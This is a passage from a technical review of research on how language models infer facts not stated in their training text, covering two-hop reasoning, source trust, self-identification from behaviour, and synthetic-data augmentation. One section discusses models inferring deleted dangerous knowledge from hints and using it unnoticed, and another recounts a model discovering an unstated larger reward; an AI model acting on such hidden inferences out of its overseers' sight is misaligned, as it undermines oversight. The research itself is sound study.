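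The two kinds of experiment also differ in two other ways. The model knows Paris and Scala from pretraining, but not Hay. And City 50337 is Paris, so the model can treat the two names as the same, but it would be wrong to treat Russ as Hay. This second difference is consistent with Huang and colleagues' proof about shared patterns, which explains how facts spread between names that the model treats alike. An experimenter could separate the effect of familiarity from that of pooling by hiding an invented city behind a number, after teaching the model the city's location and food only in fine-tuning.

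### Recognising a chatbot by its behaviour

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, combined the two kinds of inference. Abduction means reasoning from an observation to its most likely explanation, such as inferring rain from a wet lawn. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits but never demonstrated them.

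They then showed the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies had followed one of the habits, and asked the model for its name. To answer "Pangolin", the model had to recognise that its habit was replying in German and connect that habit with a name it had learned in training.

GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies, compared with 49% when it had seen no replies. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and it became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing replies full of vowels. GPT-4o-mini did not reliably identify any of the three. Both models were better at describing a chatbot's habit than at naming the chatbot, which suggests that the step from habit to name was harder.

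Only one of the six combinations of chatbot and model succeeded, and it started from 49%, so this is weak evidence of a general ability. Pangolin also comes from Berglund and colleagues' 2023 paper, which may have been in GPT-4o's pretraining data. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because a version of GPT-4o without the fine-tuning did not identify itself as any of the chatbots.

In a second experiment, they also put the observations in the training data. They trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with a growing share of words that begin with vowels. A model already trained on descriptions of Axolotl averaged 50% such words after four rounds, while a model without the descriptions needed all seven. The descriptions made the habit easier to learn, but the model did not consistently identify itself as Axolotl. It became more likely to do so in the early rounds and less likely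 later, when its behaviour was closest to Axolotl's.

Berglund and colleagues had found a larger effect of this kind in 2023 with 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. They rewarded the models for positive film reviews, and gave a reward ten times as large for answering in German, which the prompt did not mention. After 500 steps of this training, a model previously trained on descriptions of Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time. A model that had not been trained on the descriptions never discovered the larger reward.

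Imran and colleagues propose two explanations for their results but did not test either. The model may infer the habit first and then look up the name, which would be a two-hop inference. Alternatively, training may have given the name and the description similar representations, so that German replies activate both at once. The second explanation would make the task more like naming City 50337.

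### Learning which sources to trust

Training text can also contain hints about which sources are reliable. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots from two invented publications, TechNews and BusinessNews. No document stated that TechNews was more reliable, but for 40 of the chatbots, further text with no named source agreed with one publication or the other. When this text agreed with TechNews 75% of the time, the model gave TechNews's description for 92% of the remaining 20 chatbots. When it agreed with each publication equally often, the model gave TechNews's description for 60% of them.

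*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether this kind of knowledge changes how a model learns from later documents. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random codes and trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two kinds of text. Definitions linked a code to a name, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra, and separate questions and answers gave facts about the person behind the code. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags, one used only for definitions that agreed with the questions and answers and the other only for definitions that did not.

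In a second stage, the model trained only on new definitions. It later answered questions about the new codes better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag, even though it had fitted both sets of definitions equally well. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs. It increased with model size and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters.

This inference is less direct than the one about City 50337. To discover that a tag is unreliable, the model has to connect definitions with questions in other documents and then combine the results across many codes. However, each connection joins a new fact to one the model already knows, such as what Cleopatra did, and Balesni and colleagues' models could sometimes do this too. The effect disappeared when the name came before the code in the definitions, as the reversal curse would predict.

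When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind a code, it did better on definitions with an entirely new tag than on those with the reliable one. This doesn't fit the idea that the model had learned to rely on the reliable tag, and they could not explain it. The model may have mainly learned to ignore the unreliable tag. When they merged the two training stages into one, the model did favour the reliable tag over the new one.

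### Removing a fact but leaving the hints

Treutlein and colleagues ran their experiments because deleting dangerous information from the training data might not keep a model from learning it. A developer might delete every statement of how to make a pathogen, for example, but the model might still infer the missing information if the remaining documents contain enough hints. It could then use that information without writing it down, which would make it hard for people to notice.

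The experiments show that models can infer simple facts from indirect hints, but the conditions were quite different from those that worry developers. Thousands of uniform training items pointed to each hidden fact, whereas hints in ordinary text would be scattered among irrelevant documents. Treutlein and colleagues think that models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences where safety was at stake, although they add that the greater variety of pretraining data might make the inferences easier.

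The city task also withholds less than it seems to, because the experimenters removed only the link between a code number and Paris, and the model kept everything it knew about Paris. A developer who deletes a dangerous procedure wants the model not to know the procedure at all, so the model couldn't use the hints to identify something it already knew. The function *x* + 883 is a closer comparison, because the model probably had to construct it from familiar parts, but the function is very simple.

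To test this directly, researchers could remove every statement of a set of facts from a pretraining corpus, train one model on what remains, and train a second on the same text with the hints also removed. If only the first model can state the facts, it must have inferred them from the hints. The second model is necessary because a search for the statements may miss some, as Yang and colleagues' search for names could, and a model trained on a missed statement would appear to have inferred the fact. Gottesman and colleagues' labelled version of Wikipedia would make such statements easier to find.

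## Controlled trials of training text that states the inferences

A developer who wants a model to know where Russ's spouse was born can add a sentence stating the birthplace to the training data. Researchers use the term "augmentation" for adding machine-written text derived from the original training data, such as rewordings, reversed statements, deductions or complete two-hop facts.

A model can improve after such training because the added text contained the answers to the test questions, so the model only had to recall them. It can also improve because it learned to combine facts, including facts that no training text combines. The difference matters because nobody can write out every inference. In Wang and colleagues' artificial world, two-hop facts outnumbered atomic facts by about 20 to one. To find out whether a model has learned to combine facts, an experimenter has to leave some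 inferences out of the added text and test the model on those.

### What rewording achieves

The simplest augmentation adds no inferences to the training text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT and works for Meta. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a GPT-2 network from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and then asked it the same questions about the other half.

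When trained on one biography per person, the network predicted the facts in the biographies almost perfectly but answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, each in different words and with the sentences shuffled, it answered 96.6% correctly. It reached 41% when the biographies were reworded but not shuffled, and 70% when the same six sentences were shuffled five times. A network more than five times as large, trained on one biography per person, still failed on the questions after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

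To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the network's internal states. After the network trained on single biographies, the classifiers could rarely read the employer until the word just before it. The network had apparently linked Meta to the combination of Anya's birth date and university rather than to her name, so it couldn't answer a question that gave only her name. After it trained on the reworded and shuffled biographies, the classifiers could read nearly all six facts as soon as her name ended.

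Rewording some people's biographies also improved answers about others who had only one biography each, so the benefit of augmentation for plain recall extends beyond the people whose biographies are reworded.

Good recall did not make the facts easy to use. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li started with a network that could recall nearly every birth date and subject, and fine-tuned it to answer questions about those facts. For some questions, they gave each of the 100 subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score. In a second version of the training, half of the examples stated the relevant fact before the answer, as in "October; September. No." The table shows the results, in percent correct, after training on 50,000 people and testing on the others:

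| Question | Guessing | Trained and tested without the written step | Trained with the step in half the examples, tested without it | Trained the same way, tested with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was Anya born in an even month? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| Was Anya's birth month later than Sabrina's? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| What is the luckiness of Anya's subject, modulo 5? | 20.0 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 99.3 |
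| Is Anya's subject luckier than Sabrina's? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 55.0 | 99.6 |

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can't efficiently manipulate stored knowledge without writing it out. The questions about months show that this isn't an absolute limit, though the task was only to sort twelve months into two groups and the model practiced on a lot of people (50,000). With 100 subjects, even 2.5 million training examples barely helped. The network also learned to write out the step, but this practice barely improved its answers when it had to skip the step.

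Wang and colleagues' small network did learn such comparisons, perhaps because it was trained for much longer, or because it learned the facts and the comparisons together. Allen-Zhu and Li's network had already stored the facts when they added the comparisons.

### The same statements in the prompt and in the weights

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the same documents in its prompt. Most of the documents used nonsense words so that the facts could not have been in the model's earlier training data.

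Their richest data set copied a real hierarchy of 110 kinds of animals and objects, but replaced every noun, verb and adjective with made-up words. "Dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes", and "mammals are warm-blooded" became "abmes are rony". They spread the facts over 2,200 short encyclopaedia-style articles. The model had to choose among four statements, such as "gruds are rony" and "gruds are zept", where "zept" was true of something else in the data. For some categories, the articles gave only the parent category, so the model had to infer everything else.

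The other data sets were simpler. One was Berglund and colleagues' set of invented celebrities. Another had 100 comparisons between nonsense things, and a third had 69 syllogisms. The model always chose among fixed answers by giving one of them the highest probability, without seeing the list:

| What the model has to infer | Fine-tuned on the original text | Original text in the prompt | Fine-tuned on the original and added text |
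|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's name from the description, after training with the name first | Near zero | Near perfect | About as good as the prompt |
| "Glon are less dangerous than femp", from "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Worst of the three | Somewhat better | Better still |
| "All troff are yomp", from "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | Above chance | Much better | Best overall |
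| Reversals and two-step deductions in the hierarchy | Partial success | Better | Often better than the prompt |
| Facts about a category of which only the parent is known | Poor | Hardly any better | Still difficult |

The near-zero score for celebrities is worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four names. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had appeared as answers in training, regardless of the description.

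The success with the prompt confirms that the model could make most of these inferences when it could read the statements. Lampinen and colleagues therefore had a language model draw the inferences in advance and added them to the training text. They did this in two ways. For local augmentation, the model rephrased and reversed one sentence at a time. For global augmentation, it received the entire training set together with one chosen document, and wrote out what followed from that document combined with the others.

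The method also worked for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller model that was worse at using documents in its prompt. On some tests, including the syllogisms, this model did better after ordinary fine-tuning than with the documents in its prompt, but it did best after fine-tuning on the augmented text.

Only some of these tests resemble the question about Russ's spouse. In the simple syllogisms, both premises are in the same training example. In the hierarchy, the two premises can be in different articles, but choosing among four statements is easier than producing a name. A model can also choose well by association, because a creature that shares most of its properties with the abmes is probably rony too.

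### What the added text contained

The gains from augmentation look like the result that Balesni and colleagues could not get from fine-tuning. Whether these gains show a skill at combining facts depends on what the added text contained. The instructions that Lampinen and colleagues gave the model that wrote the text offer some evidence of this.

The instruction for local augmentation included an example in which "trillips are taller than zax" becomes "zax are shorter than trillips". A model that follows this example will turn "femp are more dangerous than glon" into "glon are less dangerous than femp", which is the correct answer in the test. The added text must therefore have contained a large share of the tested reversals, and perhaps nearly all of them.

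The instruction for global augmentation was to state "all the logical consequences" of a document, as explicitly and completely as possible and in the format of the source documents. Every correct answer in the hierarchy test is a logical consequence of those documents, so text that followed the instruction perfectly would have included every correct answer. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their aim as better coverage of the fine-tuning data. However, they don't report how many test statements appeared in the added text, and they didn't leave any group of facts out of the augmentation, so their results can't show that the model learned to infer anything.

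The results for categories with only a known parent fit this reading. Putting the documents in the prompt hardly helped in those categories, so the writing model probably failed to state many of the inferences, leaving the fine-tuned model little to recall.

On the hierarchy tests, every kind of augmentation was better than none, and global augmentation was only somewhat better than the rest. This is harder to explain by coverage alone, because a model that writes augmentations from a single sentence can't state a conclusion that needs two. If the same pattern holds for the two-step deductions in particular, some of the gain came from text that did not state them. The most likely reason is that a model can use a fact more freely after training on it in several forms, as Allen-Zhu and Li found. In that case, the trained model could already make some of these deductions and lacked only premises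 in a form it could use.

### Training a model on its own deductions

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues had tried a similar method on real facts a year earlier, in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024). The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. They had Llama 2 7B write down what follows from a new statement and what contradicts it, discard whatever did not fit, and train on the rest.

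A model that writes its own training text may write falsehoods, so they built in a check. The model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the method keeps the most probable set of verdicts that contains no contradiction. Suppose the starting statement is that country music comes from the United Kingdom, to which the model gives a probability of 0.6, and that it implies that the UK is famous for country music, to which the model gives 0.1. If the first is true, the second must be too. The three consistent verdicts then have these probabilities:

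- Both true: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
- Only the second true: 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04
- Both false: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The method marks both as false, although the model had at first rated the starting statement as more likely true than false. When the new statement came from a trusted source, Akyürek and colleagues fixed it as true and removed only what was inconsistent with it.

They tested the method on MQuAKE, a set of questions about the consequences of changed facts. For example, a model that learns that Rishi Sunak is now Britain's prime minister should also change its answer about the prime minister's wife. These questions join a new fact to an old one. In one version of the method, the model wrote direct implications of the new fact. In another, it first recalled other facts about the same subject and then wrote implications of them all. The table gives the percentage of multi-hop questions answered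 correctly:

| Training text | 10 new facts | 100 new facts | 1,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts only | 0.7 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| With direct implications | 20.0 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| With implications that draw on related facts | 41.7 | 14.2 | 12.3 |
| With both kinds | 30.0 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

The scores for ten facts come from only 30 questions per run, with standard errors of five to seven points in the augmented versions, so the fall from 41.7% is less dramatic than it looks. Recalling related facts helps, as expected if coverage matters. If the model recalls whom Sunak married before it writes the implications, the added text is more likely to name the prime minister's wife.

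Gains on Berglund and colleagues' reversal tests were uneven. Accuracy at naming a parent's child rose from 2.2% to 48.3%, but accuracy on names and descriptions trained in one order and tested in the other rose only from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. Akyürek and colleagues deliberately used a general instruction because one written for this benchmark "could trivially re-generate all the test examples". The general instruction probably led the model to reverse statements about parents more often than those about chancellors and film directors, though Akyürek and colleagues don't give a count.

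### Two-hop sentences about half of the people

Karmim and colleagues designed the test that these studies lack. They took Allen-Zhu and Li's 100,000 biographies, gave every person one friend and one enemy, and then divided the people into two groups of 50,000. Everyone's friend and enemy came from their own group. Each person had five reworded and shuffled biographies. Only one group, the exposed group, also appeared in two-hop text, which made up 70% of the training material in most conditions.

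They trained GPT-2 from scratch on this material and fine-tuned it on one-hop, two-hop and three-hop questions... about three-quarters of the exposed group. The test questions were about the remaining quarter and about the other group, and the network had to answer immediately. The table shows the nine kinds of added text, with percentages of correct answers. In the records, special markers label the entity, the relation and the value:

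| Added text | Example | Single facts, exposed group | Two-hop, exposed group | Single facts, other group | Two-hop, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (biographies only) | 97 | 1 | 97 | 1 |
| Single facts as records | Marcus Halloway; birthday; June 14, 1967 | 97 | 1 | 97 | 1 |
| Sentences without the bridge | Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford. | 83 | 54 | 75 | 1 |
| Sentences with the bridge | Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford. | 96 | 2 | 89 | 2 |
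| Records without the bridge | Marcus Halloway; friend.birthcity; Ashford | 96 | 71 | 40 | 1 |
| Records with the bridge | Marcus Halloway; friend; Delia Crane; birthcity; Ashford | 97 | 2 | 37 | 2 |
| Both kinds of two-hop record | As above | 98 | 69 | 48 | 1 |
| Both kinds of two-hop sentence | As above | 89 | 68 | 79 | 1 |
| All four two-hop formats | As above | 99 | 76 | 82 | 1 |
| All five formats | As above | 98 | 71 | 80 | 1 |

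None of the added text helped the network combine facts about the other group. A second network of the same size, built like Llama 3, showed the same pattern, with accuracy of at most 78% in the exposed group and 2% in the other. Without the added text, including two-hop questions in the fine-tuning data raised accuracy in the exposed group to only 8%.

The added text also reduced the network's recall of single facts about the other group, from 97% to as little as 37%. Karmim and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since the two-hop text left less room for biographies. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama-style network recalled 99% of those facts with bridge-free records and 44% with records that name the bridge, although both took up the same share of the training text. With the bridge-free records, it still answered only 1% of the two-hop questions despite its near-perfect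 recall, so poor recall did not cause the failure.

Recall of names fell the most. In a breakdown for the exposed group, the mixture of four formats reduced recall of a person's friend from 86% to 60%, but recall of a birthday only from 92% to 88%. These figures don't fit the 99% average in the main results, so they may come from a different run. If they are right, the network answered two-hop questions correctly more often (76%) than it recalled the friend (60%), which suggests that it often reached the answer without identifying the friend.

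### Why naming the bridge did not help

It seems odd that the more informative sentence was useless. The training loss explains it. Leaving aside the words in between, the two kinds of sentence train the network on these quantities:

- Bridge named: −log P(Delia Crane | Marcus Halloway's friend) − log P(Ashford | Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in)
- Bridge omitted: −log P(Ashford | Marcus Halloway's friend was born in)

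When the sentence names Delia Crane before Ashford, the network can predict Ashford from her name alone, as it would when recalling any single fact. The sentence therefore trains two separate one-hop recalls. If the sentence leaves her out, the network has to get from Marcus to Ashford in one pass, as it does in the test.

Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on augmented text worked better when they split each document into single sentences. They suggest that a similar effect may be the reason, with a model learning little from a statement that the preceding text makes easy to predict. In another trial, they taught Gemini an invented procedure for transforming formulas. With eight examples, a note on the type of formula improved the results when it came before the answer, but not when it came after. Such a note seems to help mainly because the model writes one itself at test time,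 as with Allen-Zhu and Li's written steps.

Karmim and colleagues never let their networks write out the steps, so text that names the bridge might still help train chain of thought. They suggest that such text also helps immediate answers when combined with text that omits the bridge. GPT-2 improved from 54% to 68% when it trained on both kinds, but the Llama-style network fell from 69% to 58%, so this benefit is doubtful.

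### Coverage explains both studies

Lampinen and colleagues found that a model answers better when its training text states the inferences. Karmim and colleagues found that this did not help with questions about people outside the exposed group. The findings are compatible because Lampinen and colleagues had no such group.

Even the exposed group's 76% probably reflects recall of two-hop facts stated in the training text. Karmim and colleagues describe it as transfer to unseen questions, because the fine-tuning data contained no questions about the people in the test. But the two-hop text used in pretraining included those people. Each person has eight single facts and therefore 16 two-hop facts, eight through the friend and eight through the enemy. By a rough count, the added sentences came to about 1,400 tokens per person, enough to state all 16 several times. A network trained on the statement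 that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford only had to recall it. The three-hop results fit this explanation. No added text stated any three-hop facts, and accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1% or 2% in both groups.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that augmentation creates associations for particular people and not a reusable way of combining facts. Their evidence supports this for their own data, but two features of the design made a reusable skill unlikely:

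- The variety of two-hop facts was low. With 16 two-hop facts for every eight single ones, the ratio that Wang and colleagues call φ can't exceed 2, well below any value they tried. Karmim and colleagues consider their conditions favourable because 70% of the text was two-hop, but repeating the same facts doesn't raise φ.
- Nobody in one group had a friend in the other. Ye and colleagues' networks could use an unpractised fact as the first hop if the second had served as a second hop in training. Karmim and colleagues tested only the harder case, in which neither fact had appeared in any two-hop text.

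Both studies would be easy to extend. Karmim and colleagues could give some people in the unexposed group a friend in the exposed group. Lampinen and colleagues could augment the articles about half of their categories and test deductions about the rest. If the model also improved on those deductions, it would have learned more from the added text than what the text states.

### Looking up the document instead

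Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) later came close to running that second test for reversals. In *Latent learning*, they trained small networks from scratch on 20,000 statements linking two entities, and on the reversals of 19,800 (99%) of them. Some training sequences included a statement and its reversal side by side. The networks learned to reverse a statement when it was in their input, but their accuracy was close to zero on the 200 reversals left out of training.

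The title comes from experiments in the 1920s and later, in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze containing food and water. When they later became hungry, they went straight to the food, so they had learned where it was before they needed it. Lampinen and colleagues argue that networks mostly fail to learn information that isn't useful yet, because training changes the weights only in ways that help with the current task.

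Another of their tests shows how narrow the resulting knowledge can be. They gave a network thousands of codebooks, each listing which symbols stand for which others. For some codebooks, certain pairs appeared in the list but never in an encoded message. The network could recite those pairs, and it could encode with them when the list was in its input. It could not encode with them without the list, much as Ye and colleagues' networks failed on unpractised second hops.

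One remedy is to store the training documents and put the relevant one back into the prompt when a question needs it. Networks given the document did very well on the missing reversals and the unused code pairs. Unlike augmentation, this approach doesn't require anyone to predict which inferences people will ask for.

Retrieval worked well only when the networks had learned how to use a document in the prompt. Without training sequences that gave them practice, accuracy on the two tests fell to about 12% and 6%. Retrieval helped only a little on a larger version of the nonsense hierarchy, which contained no clear practice of this kind. Lampinen and colleagues also chose the right document themselves and supplied it along with a few irrelevant ones, but finding the right document is part of the problem in a two-hop question. A search for "Russ" will bring up his marriage, but the document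 about Hay's birthplace doesn't mention him, so the system has to identify Hay before it can search for that document.

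## Synthetic data that links documents across a whole corpus

Anyone who wants to add the missing inferences to a real collection of documents first has to decide which documents to combine. Lampinen and colleagues could fit their entire training set into one prompt, but a large corpus is far too long for that. Taking the documents two at a time is the obvious alternative. For *N* documents, the number of pairs is

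*N*(*N* − 1) ÷ 2

so a million documents make about 500 billion pairs. At 340 tokens for each pair, a typical length for one synthetic question and its answer, the added text would come to 170 trillion tokens. That is more than ten times the 15 trillion or so that go into training a large open model. Most of it would also be worthless, because two documents picked at random usually have nothing to do with each other. A developer therefore needs a rule for choosing what to combine.

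### Connecting everything within one document

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, kept the number of combinations manageable by staying inside one document at a time. They wanted to teach a model the contents of a small, specialised collection. Their method, EntiGraph, has four steps:

1. A language model reads a document and lists its important entities, such as people, places and concepts.
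2. A program forms pairs and groups of three from that list.
3. The language model reads the document again, along with one pair or group, and writes about how those entities relate to each other in it.
4. The model that is supposed to learn the material trains on all this text. This is continued pretraining, further next-word training of an already trained model.

A document with 30 entities contains 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so a short text can yield a lot of training material. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to turn 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens, into 455 million tokens of synthetic text. They trained Llama 3 8B on this text and tested it on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions about the original documents. The model answered without access to the documents but could write out its reasoning.

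Training on EntiGraph's synthetic text raised the model's accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%, with gains roughly proportional to the logarithm of the amount of text. Training on the original documents alone slightly lowered accuracy, and training on paraphrases of them helped less than EntiGraph did. Without this extra training, the model scored 60.4% when it could look up passages from the documents, so EntiGraph gave about 80% of the improvement that lookup did. A model with both scored 62.6%.

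Each of these questions is about one article, so the scores don't show whether the model can connect facts from different articles. The only evidence on this is one example. After further training to follow instructions, the model compared what the journalist David Plotz wrote about American dentistry with what he wrote about the film *Fight Club*, although EntiGraph had generated no text covering both articles. Yang and colleagues call the example artificial. The request named both subjects and the model answered at length, so the example doesn't test implicit inference.

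### A mathematical model of "rearranged" knowledge

EntiGraph adds no information that wasn't already in the documents. Yang and colleagues say it helps because it "rearranges" knowledge into a form that is easier to learn, and they support this with a simplified mathematical model.

The model is a table with a row and a column for each of *V* entities. A cell contains 1 if the language model knows how the row's entity relates to the column's, and 0 if it doesn't. The source documents fill each cell with probability *p* = λ ÷ *V*, so each entity starts with about λ known relations. The synthetic text then fills further cells by repeating this procedure:

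1. Choose two entities at random, such as Russ and Showing.
2. Look for a path from the first to the second through relations in the source documents. Here the path goes through Hay.
3. If there is a path, fill the cells that link the first entity to everything along it, including the cell for Russ and Showing. If there is none, do nothing.

Accuracy in this model is the share of filled cells. It can never include pairs with no path between them, so it approaches a limit. For a large number of entities, the limit is about

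*p* + (1 − ρ)²

where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = *e*^(λ(ρ − 1)) between 0 and 1. With λ = 2, ρ is about 0.20. A thousand entities with two relations each would start with 0.2% of the cells filled and end with about 63%.

Some cells fill sooner than others. If many paths from Russ continue through Showing to other places and people, many random draws will fill the cell for Russ and Showing along the way. After *t* draws, accuracy is roughly

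accuracy(*t*) ≈ *p* + *C*(1 − Σ μ(*k*)(1 − *a*ₖ)ᵗ)

where *C* is the share of cells that can still be filled, *a*ₖ is one of several filling rates, and μ(*k*) is the proportion of those cells that fill at that rate. The curve rises steeply, then more slowly, and finally levels off. It closely fits the accuracy that Yang and colleagues measured, though a formula with this many adjustable values could fit many smooth curves.

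The theory's starting assumption, that a language model knows only the relations its training text states, matters more for two-hop questions. Under this assumption, EntiGraph works only by adding text that states more relations, and the trained model never combines facts itself. The good fit is consistent with that account but doesn't establish it, because there is no competing version of the theory in which the model learns to chain facts.

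The theory also allows more connections than EntiGraph can make. In the theory, a path can be found across all the source documents together, but EntiGraph's generating model reads one document at a time. If Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace are in different documents, EntiGraph will never write about Russ and Showing together.

*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral thesis, keeps this analysis and also presents a method that does learn from pairs of documents, called Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining. The method finds pairs of similar documents, trains a model to write the second from the first, and uses that model's output as extra pretraining text. In question answering, the synthetic documents provided about 43% of the improvement gained from 20 times as much real text without repeats for a model with 3 billion parameters, and 58% for one with 6 billion. Because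 this tests general ability, a gain could have many causes besides better inference across documents.

### Questions that need two Wikipedia pages

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WRAP++*, used hyperlinks to decide which documents to combine. They took the English Wikipedia, with about 6.7 million articles and 8.4 billion tokens, and selected two kinds of pair:

- **Mutual links:** each page links to the other. This gave about 9.6 million pairs.
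- **A shared link:** one page links to the other, and both link to the same third page. This gave about 232 million pairs.

For each pair, a model from the Qwen3 family read both pages and wrote a question that needs information from both. The instructions required the answer to begin with the reasoning, state the facts from each page, and avoid phrases such as "according to the passage", because the trained model would not be given the pages. A typical answer is about 210 words long. One question is which films won second Oscars for the original composer of Christopher Nolan's *Tenet* and for his replacement. The answer is that Hans Zimmer turned down *Tenet* to work on *Dune*, which won him his second Oscar, and that his replacement, Ludwig Göransson, won his second for *Oppenheimer*.

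The result was about 240 million questions with answers, or 83 billion tokens. Earlier methods, which write questions about one page at a time, produced 5.4 billion tokens from the same articles, or 17.4 billion with a wider range of prompts. Zhou and colleagues trained two OLMo 3 models on each of these collections and tested them on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The table gives the percentage of questions that a model answered correctly at least once in 128 attempts, a measure known as pass@128:

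| Additional training text | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.76 | 42.35 |
| Questions about single pages | 39.55 | 44.43 |
| Questions about single pages, more prompts | 43.69 | 47.91 |
| Questions about linked pairs (WRAP++) | 49.13 | 53.97 |

Models trained on text from linked pairs were still improving when that text ran out, whereas text from single pages had stopped helping much earlier. Part of WRAP++'s advantage is therefore that it can produce more useful text from the same source.

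### Better recall or better inference

Getting one answer right in 128 attempts is an easy target. A model that has only a 1% chance of being right each time will succeed at least once for about 72% of questions:

1 − 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.72

Zhou and colleagues chose this measure to test whether a fact is in the model at all, not only whether it is the model's first answer. Scores measured over fewer attempts also rose, but they depend heavily on the number of attempts. After training on about 8 billion tokens from the pairs with a shared link, the smaller model answered 44.4% of questions within 128 attempts and 15.7% within eight.

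SimpleQA is also a poor test of two-hop inference, because most of its questions, such as who composed the music for a film, ask for a single fact that Wikipedia states. The higher scores show that a model recalls single facts better after training on questions that connect them with other facts. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that varied statements of a fact make it easier to retrieve.

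Comparisons at an equal budget of about 8 billion tokens help to separate the possible causes. All the figures are pass@128 for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.76 |
| Linked pages placed one after the other | 35.43 |
| Questions about linked pairs, each preceded by both pages | 38.93 |
| Ordinary Wikipedia pages | 39.23 |
| Questions about single pages, more prompts | about 42.6 |
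| Questions about random pairs | 43.46 |
| Questions about linked pairs | 45.11 |
| Questions about linked pairs, written by a larger model | 47.70 |

Choosing linked pages instead of random ones added 1.65 points. Training on questions about random pairs was already more than four points better than training on ordinary Wikipedia text, and slightly better than training on questions about single pages, even though the generating model often had to make up a relationship between the two subjects. The benefit may come mainly from restating facts rather than from teaching the model how the subjects relate, because an answer about two unrelated pages still repeats facts from both.

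Zhou and colleagues take the poor result for concatenated pages as evidence that a model needs explicit questions to learn from related documents, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Two typical pages total about 14,000 characters, or 3,500 tokens, so 8 billion tokens hold only about two million pairs of pages, compared with more than 20 million questions with answers. The concatenated pages probably covered fewer subjects and repeated the popular ones, which would also explain why they did worse than ordinary Wikipedia text.

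The answers in WRAP++ name every intermediate entity before the conclusion, which is another reason to doubt that it trains implicit inference. In Karmim and colleagues' experiment, sentences that named the bridge entity hardly improved immediate answers to two-hop questions. Such text might well improve chain of thought, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test the models on multi-hop questions, with or without written steps.

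The researchers measured broader abilities after mixing 6 billion tokens of this text into a 100-billion-token stage of OLMo's normal training. The average over 12 general tests stayed about the same, at 68.2%. Scores rose on some tests, including one of general knowledge, but fell on both tests that the researchers classify as reasoning, from 85.2% to 82.4% and from 74.2% to 73.0%. Changes this small may be noise, but they show no general improvement in reasoning.

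A direct test would hold out the questions for some linked pairs of pages from the training data, but keep each of those pages in other pairs. It would then ask two-hop questions about the held-out pairs without letting the model write out intermediate steps. To show that the model combines the facts, its accuracy on these questions would have to improve more than its recall of the single facts.

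### Multi-hop questions without combined documents

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did use multi-hop questions in *SPA*. They had a language model rewrite each source text using seven fixed prompts, which produced key concepts, a mind map, implications, critical-thinking questions, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation. They compared the results with EntiGraph and with Active Reading (Oguz and colleagues), in which the generating model first invents study strategies for each document, such as paraphrasing it or linking it to other knowledge, and then applies them.

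One of the tests, MultiHop-RAG, has 609 news articles and questions that draw on more than one of them. The researchers produced 15 million tokens with each method, trained two models on each set, and asked for direct answers without showing the articles. They graded only the first sentence of each reply. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Training text | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
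|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | 73.2 |
| EntiGraph | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| Active Reading | 83.3 | 84.4 |
| SPA | 86.6 | 88.4 |

All three methods rewrite one article at a time, so the added text doesn't state inferences that combine two articles. The models therefore seem to have made the connections themselves, without writing out their steps.

However, a model could answer these questions without combining facts from different articles. Both models answered most of them correctly before training on the articles, so many answers must be guessable or already familiar. The questions also contain many clues. One asks for a company that was a customer and payment processor for a related company, held $5.82 billion of a cryptocurrency called FTT, and appeared in reports by three named publications. Several articles may describe this company, Alameda Research, but a model that remembers any one of them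 has a good chance of naming it. By contrast, neither fact alone is enough to suggest where Russ's spouse was born.

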